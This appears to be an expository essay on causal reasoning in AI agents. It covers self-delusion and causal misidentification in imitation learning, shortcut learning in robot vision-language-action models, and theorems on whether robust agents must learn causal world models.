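The remedy is for the agent to treat its observations as evidence and its own actions as interventions. It can draw a guess about the hidden fact from its current beliefs, do what the expert would do if the guess were true, and then learn only from the result. Brains may do something similar. According to one hypothesis, people cannot tickle themselves because the motor system sends the senses a copy of each command, so the brain does not mistake the effects of its own movements for outside events.

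Applying the remedy requires knowing which way the causal arrows point. Suppose an assistant waits for the player to name a box and then puts the prize in it. The recordings would look the same as before, with the prize always in the chosen box, but now the choice determines where the prize is, and P(prize | do(a)) = 1. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so the imitator could not learn which game it is playing from any number of recordings.

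A model can also learn the right habit from an expert. In the training scheme that Ortega and colleagues propose, the model takes its own action at each step and the expert then reveals what it would have done. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability, but the game continues from the model's action. The model's actions in these games carry no information about the hidden fact, so the model learns not to treat them as evidence about it. The scheme needs an expert who is available during training, because old recordings do not show how the expert would have responded to the model's moves. Some recordings can still teach an agent to experiment.

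The error disappears when nothing relevant is hidden from the imitator. If the imitator can see where the prize is, its choice adds no evidence about the location, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same prediction. The error is small when observations reveal almost everything the expert knew. A robot that can see all the objects the expert saw may never make this error. A chatbot is more prone to it, because people's writing depends on memories and intentions that the text does not contain.

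### Whether reinforcement learning removes it from language agents

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the problem by design, because it treats actions as choices to compare rather than as evidence about the world. Most language models get some training on their own outputs after learning to imitate text. In theory, this should reduce self-delusion, because the model's actions in that data depend only on what it could see.

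Douglas and colleagues tested this using a small model and a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five varied. The model learned from recordings of experts who always knew the full code, so it learned to predict that the lock would open once a player had set the last five switches. When it played by itself, it had to guess those five digits but still predicted that the lock would open.

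The researchers then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. Their measure of delusion, the gap between predicted and true chances of success, fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. The model's accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training mostly corrected what the model expected from its guesses. More recordings or a larger model would not have done this, because the model was already predicting the experts correctly.

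Their paper also describes a related error, in which the model misjudges its own future actions. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart, because few of those who start with a diamond follow it with two more. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two times in three, even though it would follow a first diamond with two more and win. If it is repeatedly retrained on its own wins, its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on optimal play in a broad class of games.

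The evidence from real language agents is less direct. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a game with ten buttons and a history in which one button appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. Schmied and colleagues attribute this habit to pretraining on text. They propose reinforcement learning as a countermeasure, and in their tests it made models explore more, although still less than they should.

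However, this habit is probably not self-delusion. Self-delusion comes from hidden facts, so making a model larger should not remove it, yet the model with 27 billion parameters picked the most frequent button only 14% of the time. The researchers also generated the histories with a random player, whose choices did not depend on hidden facts.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a different pattern when it measured how well models carry out long sequences of simple steps. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the task was to look up numbers and keep a running total. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not have the problem. Their accuracy at the hundredth turn held steady even when every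 earlier answer in the history was wrong.

The errors in that task look more like those in the card game, since nothing in the task is hidden in the way the prize is. A transcript full of mistakes is evidence of a careless writer, and a model that imitates such a writer well makes more mistakes. The improvement in thinking models fits the theory, because developers usually train them with reinforcement learning. But these models also work through each step again before answering, and that alone might explain the improvement.

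Models can rely more on earlier guesses when questions are hard. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after placing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers, and seeing an answer made models more confident even if it was incorrect. However, some of the planted answers came from the user, and a user's opinion can be evidence.

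Researchers could test this more cleanly by having a model guess a fact it cannot see and checking whether the guess raises its confidence. They would run the test before and after reinforcement learning. Until someone does this with large models, support for the claim that reinforcement learning removes self-delusion from language agents will come mainly from theory and toy games.

### The brake light

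*Causal misidentification* means treating an effect or a mere correlate of the right action as the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from recordings that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the driver usually keeps braking for a while after the light comes on, the network can predict the driver's actions well by braking whenever it sees the light. On the road, the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so the network doesn't brake for pedestrians. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to rely on its view of the road, and it drives well.

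The usual check on a trained model, testing it on recordings it has not seen, does not reveal this mistake because the light and the braking go together in those recordings too. The correlation breaks only when the network starts driving.

To produce the error on purpose, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on five control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the video games was a small number printed on the screen. These networks needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's actions better on new recordings but scored fewer points when it played.

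The same pattern had already appeared in driving research. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Dequan Wang and others, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent positions:

| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
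| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted better but drove worse. The figures for interventions and collisions vary widely between runs, so the difference in distance is the most striking result. The worse driving was later attributed to causal misidentification, though not by Wang and colleagues. That interpretation explains why the extra information improved prediction but harmed driving.

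### Finding the real causes by trying them out

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that includes experiments, because the recordings cannot show which inputs the expert responded to. Each of the n inputs may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. They train one network to cover all of them, since training a separate network for each would take too long. The network also receives a list of which inputs to use, and the rest are blanked out. The list changes at random during training, so the finished network contains a policy for every graph.

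The second stage finds the right policy through interventions. The agent can try different policies and record the total reward for each attempt, or it can find the situations where the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do in them. In both cases, an algorithm uses the results to estimate how much each input helps, so it does not have to test every graph.

On the two simplest tasks, trying out policies nearly closed the gap within tens of attempts, and the researchers confirmed that the method had picked the true causes. A rival imitation method needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on the hopping robot. Asking the expert also helped on these tasks but did not work for the video games.

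For the games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Even 30 inputs allow more than a billion graphs, yet the method matched the unconfounded version in two of the three games. In Pong, it kept the numbers that encoded the ball and paddles and discarded those that encoded the printed digit.

This method works best when each input represents a single variable. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of one task so that each mixed real causes with irrelevant variables, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. An agent that sees only pixels therefore has to find suitable variables first, which is the problem Cohen raised about robots. The method also identifies only what the expert responded to, and a policy could get that right without any model of how cars or games work.

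### Telling the two errors apart

Both errors can make an agent repeat its own past actions. The deluded slot-machine player keeps pulling the same arm, and a misguided driver who has started to brake keeps braking because the light is on. An observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone which error caused it, but can often find out by changing what the agent can see.

The player in the prize game lacks information that the expert had, so telling it where the prize is removes the delusion. The driver has all the information it needs, and hiding the dashboard helps it. Hiding past actions would not work for the slot-machine player, because it could no longer tell which arm had paid out.

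Real recordings can involve both kinds of problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of a program that learns to price airline tickets by imitating experts. The experts know about seasonal events that the records leave out. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final prices, but the experts don't know these costs when they set their profit margins. The program should try to infer the seasonal events from past data, because the experts were responding to them, but it should not copy the effects of the cost fluctuations.

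Their method separates the two using only fixed recordings. It relies on older parts of the record, which still help predict the present situation but are no longer connected to the present cost fluctuations. It assumes that the noise fades after a known number of steps and that it simply adds to the expert's action. Shao and colleagues note that exact imitation is generally impossible without further assumptions.

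### Robots that follow the camera instead of the instruction

The experiments from 2019 used small networks. Many newer robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Recent studies have found a form of causal misidentification in these models too, usually called *shortcut learning*, even though most of them build on a model that has already learned from huge numbers of images and texts. If each task in the training data comes with its own camera angle or background, a model can learn to identify the task from the scenery and ignore the instruction.

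In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0, a Physical Intelligence model already trained on large robot datasets, to do two tasks with a real robot arm. Each task was filmed from a different angle. When they swapped the angles, the robot often did the task it had learned from that angle instead of the one it was told to do. It completed the correct task in only 20% of trials, and its *shortcut degree*, a human rating of how far it followed the camera angle, was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simulation, three other models told to put a spoon on a towel tried to pick up a Coke can instead.

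Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran a similar test in simulation on several models. They trained each model on two tasks with very different camera angles, then swapped the angles. The table gives average results before and after a remedy they tried, called *task scrubbing*.

| Model | Followed the camera, before | After | Did the right task, before | After |
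|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% | 10% | 73% |

All the models were trained on the same demonstrations, but SmolVLA never took the shortcut, even though it is much smaller than π0. The data therefore don't fully determine whether a model goes wrong. General ability didn't predict which models would go wrong either. When Gerigk and colleagues rebuilt SmolVLA around the vision-language model with the best benchmark scores, the new version often followed the camera.

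Experiments that blocked the flow of information at different layers showed that images push a model towards the shortcut early in its processing. In the more robust models, the instruction corrects this in later layers.

Task scrubbing adds a small classifier trained to identify the task from the model's processed images. Training adjusts the image processing to make the classifier fail, so the visual signal keeps shifting and the instruction becomes easier to rely on. A new classifier can still recover the task from the processed images afterwards. In one of three training runs, however, π0.5 kept following the camera about 90% of the time, and the model's average success on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

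Another remedy is to train the model to predict the near future. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) first trained an encoder to give the same summary of a video clip regardless of camera angle, lighting or background. They then trained their robot model to predict this summary for the next few moments and to base its actions partly on the prediction. When camera angles were swapped, the original model never did the right task and had a shortcut degree of 0.73, while the new model succeeded 58% of the time and had a shortcut degree of 0.05.

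Leaving the camera angle out of the video summary removed the shortcut. Predicting the future was not enough, since a version that predicted ordinary video summaries, with the camera angle still mixed in, never succeeded and had a shortcut degree of 0.65. On a real robot, the full method raised success from 29.7% to 80.2%, but a version that used a summary of the present moment did about as well, at 83.3%. An agent with a world model can therefore still make such errors, because a model that predicts what comes next can preserve the misleading correlation.

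These experiments created strong correlations on purpose, usually with only two tasks or groups of tasks. They show how easily a capable model learns a shortcut when the data contain one, but they do not measure how often robots in regular use do so. The remedies also depend on people deciding in advance what is irrelevant. Kim and colleagues chose which visual changes their encoder should ignore, and Gerigk and colleagues decided that the instruction should determine the task. Their robots act more as if they understood the causes, but much of the causal knowledge came from the researchers.

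### Whether more varied data would be enough

There is good evidence for part of the claim that these failures come from narrow training data and that models trained on enough variety will stop making them. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, their real robot's shortcut degree fell from 0.6 to 0 and its success rose from 20% to 75%. The camera angle no longer determined the task, so it did not reliably indicate the right action. Adding artificially generated images of the original tasks from the other angle also raised success, to 55%.

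The amount of variety matters less than whether it breaks the misleading correlation. In another experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, so the angle now identified the task. Success with unfamiliar pairings fell to zero.

In their mathematical analysis, two datasets share no tasks and no camera angles. The strength of the link between task and angle, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 4 / (C + 4), where C is the total variety within the datasets in bits. With one task and one angle in each dataset, C is 0 and the strength is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, C is 8 and the strength falls to one third. Yet the angle still identifies with certainty which dataset a demonstration came from, and only overlap between the datasets removes that clue.

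More data alone has not solved the problem. The largest open robot dataset, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million episodes, but they come from many separate collections with little visual overlap. Xing and colleagues point out that the developers of π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoided it and instead built datasets in which they held some factors fixed and varied others systematically.

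Artificial variety has limits too. Kim and colleagues trained their original model on the same altered images as their improved one. The two did equally well under normal conditions, but when the lighting, background, camera or image quality changed, the original model succeeded 38.2% of the time and the improved one 69.1%. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that adding too much synthetic video can make a robot's training unstable. A carefully chosen mix improved success in unfamiliar conditions by more than 54%.

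So varied data can prevent causal misidentification if the people collecting it know which correlations to break, or break them by chance. In the brake light example, including cars with broken bulbs would help. A collector who did not suspect the light might instead record a thousand new roads with a working light in every car, which would leave the correlation intact.

Self-delusion is harder to fix this way. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of actions and results, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. In the prize game, more recordings would only show the expert finding the prize every time. The imitator would have to play a few rounds itself to see that its own guesses are right only about half the time.

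## The argument that robust agents must learn a causal model

A robot stops relying on camera angle once its training data break the link between the angle and the task, and it can do this without any model of how the objects in front of it work. But Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that, for a broad class of tasks, removing misleading correlations one by one cannot make a robot cope with every change unless it also learns what causes what. If an agent keeps its regret low under a wide enough range of shifts, anyone who knows its policy and goal can use them to compute an approximate causal model of its environment, which becomes more accurate as the regret falls.

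Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a similar claim in the title of their 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but their theorem was weaker. As Richens and Everitt point out, the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial.

*Transportability* theory, which Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed, comes closer. It determines when the causal effects known in one population are enough to calculate those in another, given a causal graph and the places where the two populations differ. A simple case is the earlier forecast for the hospital's new strain, which kept the recovery rates and replaced only the share of severe patients.

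But transportability theory covers only agents whose assumptions all take the form of causal graphs. A neural network may have other built-in tendencies, such as a preference for simple functions, and these might be enough for good decisions. Using transportability to prove that agents need causal models would assume the conclusion. Richens and Everitt therefore consider only the agent's decisions, not how it works or how it was trained.

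### Influence diagrams and local interventions

Their proof describes a task with a *causal influence diagram*, a causal Bayesian network with two special nodes. One is the agent's decision, which has no fixed probability table because the agent's policy sets its probabilities. The other is the utility, or payoff, which is a fixed function of its direct causes. The remaining nodes are "chance" variables that make up the environment. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can see when it chooses.

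Richens and Everitt give the example of a medical assistant that diagnoses patients from their symptoms and treatment, and is rewarded for correct diagnoses. In its training data, people take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkillers are evidence of disease. The assistant is then used on a patient who always takes painkillers because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. This patient's painkillers aren't evidence of a new illness, so an assistant that relies on the old correlation may give a wrong diagnosis.

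The prescription is a *local intervention*. Such an intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where the function f doesn't depend on any other variable. The new probability table is

P(v | pa; σ) = Σ P(v′ | pa), adding up over every old value v′ for which f(v′) = v.

Here σ denotes the intervention and pa the values of the variable's direct causes. If f is constant, the intervention is the ordinary do(X = x). But a local intervention can also leave a variable dependent on its causes. Ceriscioli and Mohan give an example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. A coin decides whether a player rolls a six-sided or a twelve-sided die. The intervention adds one to the result, turning 12 into 1, but the result still depends on the coin.

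A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions, each with a given probability. For example, adding random noise to a camera image is a mixture. Richens and Everitt consider only such shifts because they make sense for any causal graph. A shift that made symptoms depend on painkillers would create a cycle if painkillers already depended on symptoms, so describing it would reveal part of the graph that the proof is supposed to recover.

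Two more assumptions complete the setting. The task must be *unmediated*, meaning that the decision does not influence the payoff by changing the environment. Diagnosing a disease is unmediated, but treating it is not, because treatment changes the patient's condition. The task must also have *domain dependence*, meaning that no single policy is best for all possible probabilities in the environment. Otherwise, an agent could always follow that policy without knowing anything about the environment.

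### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers agents that always choose optimally. For almost all influence diagrams that meet the two assumptions, the agent's optimal policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all variables upstream of the payoff. These variables include ones the agent never observes.

Theorem 2 covers agents that make mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ under each of these shifts, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The error in each probability is at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small. The approximate graph may leave out weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.

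Theorem 3 is the converse. A causal Bayesian network that includes all common causes is enough to find the optimal policy under any of these shifts, and more general ones, for any payoff that depends on the network's variables. If the network's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the regret grows linearly in ε.

### Reading a causal effect off a switching point

Suppose an agent guesses the value of a variable Y, which is either 0 or 1, and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Before guessing, it sees only a description of any intervention on the environment. An outsider knows the reward rule and can observe the agent's guesses, but cannot see Y or another variable, X, that may affect Y. The outsider wants to know p = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

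With probability q the environment undergoes do(X = 1), and otherwise it undergoes do(Y = 0). A guess of 1 is right only if the intervention was on X and Y then turned out to be 1, so its expected payoff is q × p. A guess of 0 is right in all other cases and has an expected payoff of 1 − q × p. When q is small, 0 is the better guess. The two are equally good when q × p = 1/2, so an optimal agent switches to 1 at q = 1/(2p). If the outsider sees it switch at q = 0.625, then

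P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

The outsider now repeats the procedure with do(X = 0). If the agent switches at q = 0.833, the answer is 1 / (2 × 0.833) = 0.6. Since 0.6 differs from 0.8, X affects Y. (If Y were usually 0 after an intervention on X, the agent would never switch, and the outsider would mix in do(Y = 1) instead.)

The same method works for variables further upstream. Suppose a third variable W affects Y only through X. The outsider mixes do(W = 1) with do(Y = 0), and the agent switches at q = 0.667, so P(Y = 1 | do(W = 1)) is 0.75. Given the earlier results, W = 1 must make X = 1 with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. The full proof repeats this step for every variable upstream of the payoff.

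It also recovers the causes of what the agent sees. Suppose an agent diagnoses a disease from a cough. With probability q, the environment gives the patient the disease, which produces a cough with probability r. Otherwise, it removes the disease and adds a cough. The probability that the patient has both the disease and a cough is then q × r, and the probability of a cough without the disease is 1 − q. The agent should switch its diagnosis where these are equal, so if it switches at q = 0.8, we can infer that r = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

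An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With regret of at most δ, it can make the worse guess only while the two expected payoffs differ by no more than δ, so p lies between (1 − δ)/(2q) and (1 + δ)/(2q). For δ = 0.05, the two estimates in the example become ranges, 0.76 to 0.84 and 0.57 to 0.63. These don't overlap, so the outsider can still be sure that X affects Y. For δ = 0.2, the ranges are 0.64 to 0.96 and 0.48 to 0.72, which overlap, so the outsider has to leave the arrow out. An agent that guesses at random never has a regret above 0.5 in this game, so an agent can meet a bound of 0.5 without any knowledge.

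We can check Theorem 3 on the same numbers. An agent that believes p is 0.76 when p is really 0.8 switches at 0.658 instead of 0.625. Between those two points it guesses wrong, but it loses at most about 0.05 by doing so.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one binary decision and two hidden binary variables. They simulated an agent that chose at random whenever its worse option was within the regret bound. Even with the bound at 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the two decisions, the method found the correct causal graph in about 90% of environments, compared with half for a random guess. The method therefore doesn't require near-perfect agents, at least in tiny environments. The test is only weak evidence about real AI systems, because the agents were simulated and the method was given the list of variables and the payoff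 rule.

### Doctors and transfer learning

Suppose a doctor who sorts patients by risk moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that sometimes cures one disease and sometimes causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment. Richens and Everitt argue that to keep making good judgements, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms affect one another. A medical AI would need similar knowledge to do the same.

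The theorems also limit *transfer learning*, in which a model trains on data from some settings and then has to perform well in others. The learned policy depends on the training data and the learning method's assumptions. If the policy performs well under all the relevant shifts, the data and assumptions together must be enough to determine the causal model, so transfer learning of this kind implicitly involves causal discovery.

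Suppose a program guesses whether people are in a low mood from how well they sleep. In its training data, 30% of people have a low mood. Of these, 80% sleep badly, compared with 10% of everyone else. So 77% of bad sleepers have a low mood, and the program learns to answer "low mood" for them.

Then building work starts to keep everyone awake. If low mood causes bad sleep, bad sleep is no longer evidence of low mood, and the program should answer "no low mood" because only 30% of people have a low mood. If bad sleep causes low mood, 77% of people will now have a low mood, and the program should keep its old answer, "low mood". The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so the program needs a further assumption or other data to choose between them.

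Those other data don't have to include the correct answers. Suppose the program also receives sleep records, without mood data, from a place where a treatment has relieved everyone's low mood. If low mood causes bad sleep, the share of bad sleepers there will have fallen from 31% to 10%. If bad sleep causes low mood, the share will still be 31%.

### How demanding the premises are

The agent has to be robust to interventions on *every* variable upstream of the payoff, including hidden ones, in every combination. Each yes-or-no variable can be left alone, set to yes, set to no or flipped, so ten such variables give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, not counting mixtures of them. The regret bound also has to hold for each shift separately, so an agent that does well under nearly all of them but badly under one doesn't satisfy the premise. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) argues that this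 requirement is much stronger than necessary, and recovers a similar kind of interventional knowledge from a bound on average regret over a family of goals.

No existing system has shown robustness on that scale, and most people would not show it either. Richens and Everitt do not claim otherwise. Their result is conditional on such robustness, and it is most informative about agents that come close to it.

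The next premise is that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this assumption doesn't weaken their conclusion. An agent that can adapt to an unknown shift can also adapt to a known one, because it can ignore the extra information. Any knowledge needed to adapt to known shifts is therefore also needed to adapt to unknown ones.

The argument is correct, but it applies only to agents that do well without the description. In the guessing game, an agent that does not know whether Y has been set to 0 or to 1 has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. A real agent can meet the theorem's standard only if it can infer enough from its observations about what has changed, and detecting a change is often the hard part.

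Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) study this harder problem in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*. Their agent already has a causal model, and after each observation it updates a joint estimate of the state of the world and the shift that has occurred. They prove that the problem keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on. However, observation may still not identify the shift. For example, if a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time, someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails.

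The phrase "almost all environments" excludes cases where a variable affects the payoff but never its average. For example, X might make a price fluctuate more widely around the same average. If the payoff is proportional to the price, X never changes which decision is best, so its effect can't be inferred from any policy. As with faithfulness, the defence is that such an exact balance has probability zero.

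I would not rely much on that defence for systems designed to balance, but this premise is still the least troubling of the four. A near-balance matters more in practice, but it amounts to a weak causal link, and Theorem 2 already allows for an imperfect agent missing weak links.

### Agents whose actions change the environment

The restriction to unmediated tasks is more serious, because it excludes most of what people mean by acting. Unmediated tasks include classifying an image or diagnosing a patient, but not driving a car or prescribing the hospital's drug, which helps by changing whether patients recover. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to mediated tasks.

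In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that robust agents must learn a causal model even when their actions affect their payoff through other variables. In an example from their workshop paper, the agent's action influences a variable B, which may influence another variable A, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches A. When the environment applies do(B = 0) with probability q and do(A = 1) otherwise, the agent switches actions at q = 5/7, which implies that A = 0 with probability 0.7 when B = 0. The same procedure gives a probability of 0.1 when B = 1, so B affects A. The 2024 theorem did not cover links like this one, which lie between the agent's action and its payoff.

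The extension has a price. The workshop version lists nine assumptions, and these are the most important:

- The agent's policy is exactly optimal under every mixture of local interventions. Ceriscioli and Mohan left the case of bounded regret to future work.
- The outsider knows all the variables and the payoff function, and the action itself enters into the payoff, for example as a cost.
- The outsider already knows which variables directly cause the decision, which ones it directly affects, what else causes those, and how all of these are linked.
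- The outsider also knows the probability tables of the variables that the action directly affects.

The last two assumptions are important for an agent that acts on causes. In the hospital, the drug directly affects recovery, so the four recovery rates would have to be given to the method as inputs. The method could infer from the agent's policy how common severe cases are, but not that the drug helps. In another of Ceriscioli and Mohan's examples, an agent that controls a sprinkler sees what month it is and wants the grass to be wet. The assumptions supply the whole graph and the effect of the sprinkler on the grass, leaving only probabilities such as the chance of rain in each month for the method to learn.

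So this version of the proof shows that a robust agent's policy encodes what happens beyond the first step of its influence on the world, but not that it encodes the first step itself.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the method to tasks with many steps, provided that the mechanisms stay the same over time. They use a farm's irrigation system to show what can otherwise go wrong. An outsider who studied two days in the rainy season would conclude that irrigation does not affect soil moisture, because rain has already saturated the ground. That conclusion would be false in the dry season.

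### Whether the premise already contains the conclusion

One can accept the proof and still object to its premise. The premise describes an agent that makes a nearly optimal decision given any intervention on any relevant variable. Such an agent already responds correctly to interventions, so it would hardly be surprising if it had causal knowledge. Theorems 2 and 3 even show that having this ability is equivalent to having that knowledge, which makes the premise as strong as the conclusion.

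Richens and Everitt's best reply is that the premise concerns a single decision. The guesses of an agent that only ever guesses Y also reveal how W affects X, though one might expect the agent to encode only a few facts about Y. The optimal decisions for this one task determine the answers to all questions about interventions for the variables upstream of the payoff. Observations almost never do this, according to the causal hierarchy theorem.

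For unmediated tasks, the theorem also rules out the plausible alternative that a network's built-in tendencies could make it robust to every distributional shift without encoding causal relations, the way a person can learn to catch a ball without learning mechanics.

I think the objection is right about how the theorem can be used, but the theorem isn't empty. To use it to show that a particular system has a causal model, one must first show that the system is robust. That premise is so strong that establishing it takes about as much evidence as testing the system's causal knowledge directly. The theorem is more useful in reverse. If the data and assumptions behind a system cannot determine the causal relations that matter, the system will fail under some shift, however well it has done so far.

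### Encoding a model and using one

A second objection concerns the word "learned". Richens and Everitt prove that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, so an outsider could compute one from the other. The proof does not show that the agent contains the model as a separate part or consults it when it chooses. Similarly, someone could work out the length of the lunar month from a long enough tide table, even though the table contains no model of the moon.

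A well-known parallel in decision theory is a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, described in *General agents contain world models* (2025). The theorem shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves *as if* it had definite beliefs and maximised an expected payoff. It does not show whether the agent actually performs any such calculation.

The theorems start from a list of good policies, one for each shift, and do not depend on how the agent found them. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients with two hidden diseases. Whenever somebody cures one of the diseases across the population, the doctor finds the new best policy by trial and error. An outsider who recorded all these policies could work out how the diseases affect each other, but the doctor might have kept only a running average for each option. The causal information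 came from the environment each time. To conclude that the agent itself has this knowledge, Richens and Everitt have to add the assumption that it adapts without retraining.

Even then, the theorem does not show where the agent's knowledge came from, because the proof would also apply to a policy that engineers wrote by hand. Of the four conditions for grounded agency, the theorem assumes much of the fourth, that choices adapt when mechanisms change, and derives a weak form of the first, that the agent represents mechanisms. It does not show whether the agent inferred those mechanisms from evidence or whether its choices depend on the representation.

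The best reply is that no lookup table could hold a separate answer for every shift, because there are infinitely many possible mixtures. So an agent with limited memory has to compute its answers, and a causal model is a very compact way to do so. For example, if ten yes-or-no variables form a simple chain, a causal Bayesian network needs only 19 numbers. A highly robust agent is therefore likely to have an internal model, but nobody has proved that there are no other compact methods.

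Some later work looks more closely at the agent's internals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) analyzes how an agent turns its history into memory, rather than analyzing its policy. However, an agent can remember a fact without that fact influencing any of its decisions.

The best way to determine whether an agent uses a model is to change the representation inside the agent and check whether its behaviour changes to match. The theorem cannot supply this kind of evidence. Richens and Everitt point to a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, altered that representation, and saw the network's predictions change accordingly, even for positions outside its training data.

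### Agents that are robust to only some shifts

Every real agent is robust to some shifts and not to others. Richens and Everitt expect that a smaller set of shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they do not prove how much.

The guessing game suggests that robustness to a shift supports conclusions only about the mechanisms that the shift puts to use. If the agent copes with do(X = 1) but not with do(X = 0), the outsider learns that Y = 1 with probability 0.8 when X is set to 1, but not the probability when X is set to 0, and so has no evidence that X affects Y. If the agent copes with interventions on X but not on W, its policy shows how X affects Y but may contain nothing about what affects X.

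By this standard, a robot that does the right task after someone swaps the camera angles has shown that its choice of task does not depend on the angle, but not that it knows why a spoon falls when the gripper opens. AlphaFold's predictions do not change the protein, so its task is unmediated and the 2024 theorem could in principle apply to it. But the mutation experiments showed that AlphaFold 3 lacks the robustness needed to infer from the theorem that it has a causal model of binding.

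It is not yet known which limited sets of shifts are enough to determine the whole model. An agent may also face only new goals, in an environment whose mechanisms never change. According to *General agents contain world models*, handling new goals requires strictly less knowledge of the environment than adapting to new environments does.

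## How much causal knowledge the pursuit of many goals requires

Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs a model to meet new goals in a world whose mechanisms stay the same. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" that "the world is its own best model". A robot that can look again whenever it needs a fact has little reason to store one, and Brooks expected all intelligent behaviour to emerge from such loops of perception and action. Others hold that an agent can choose well among its actions only if it can predict what they will do.

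*General agents contain world models* notes that agents without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks, but that there is also growing evidence that such agents build models implicitly as they learn. Examples like these can't prove that a model is necessary, and the best-known attempt at a proof is more than fifty years old.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes a system S and a regulator R that together determine an outcome Z. At an airport, for example, S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and R is what happens in the control tower. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measure the variation by the entropy H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

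In each state of the system, all the actions that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy of the outcomes. The regulator can therefore use just one action in each state without raising the entropy, which makes its action a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby count that function as a model of the system, and they infer that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

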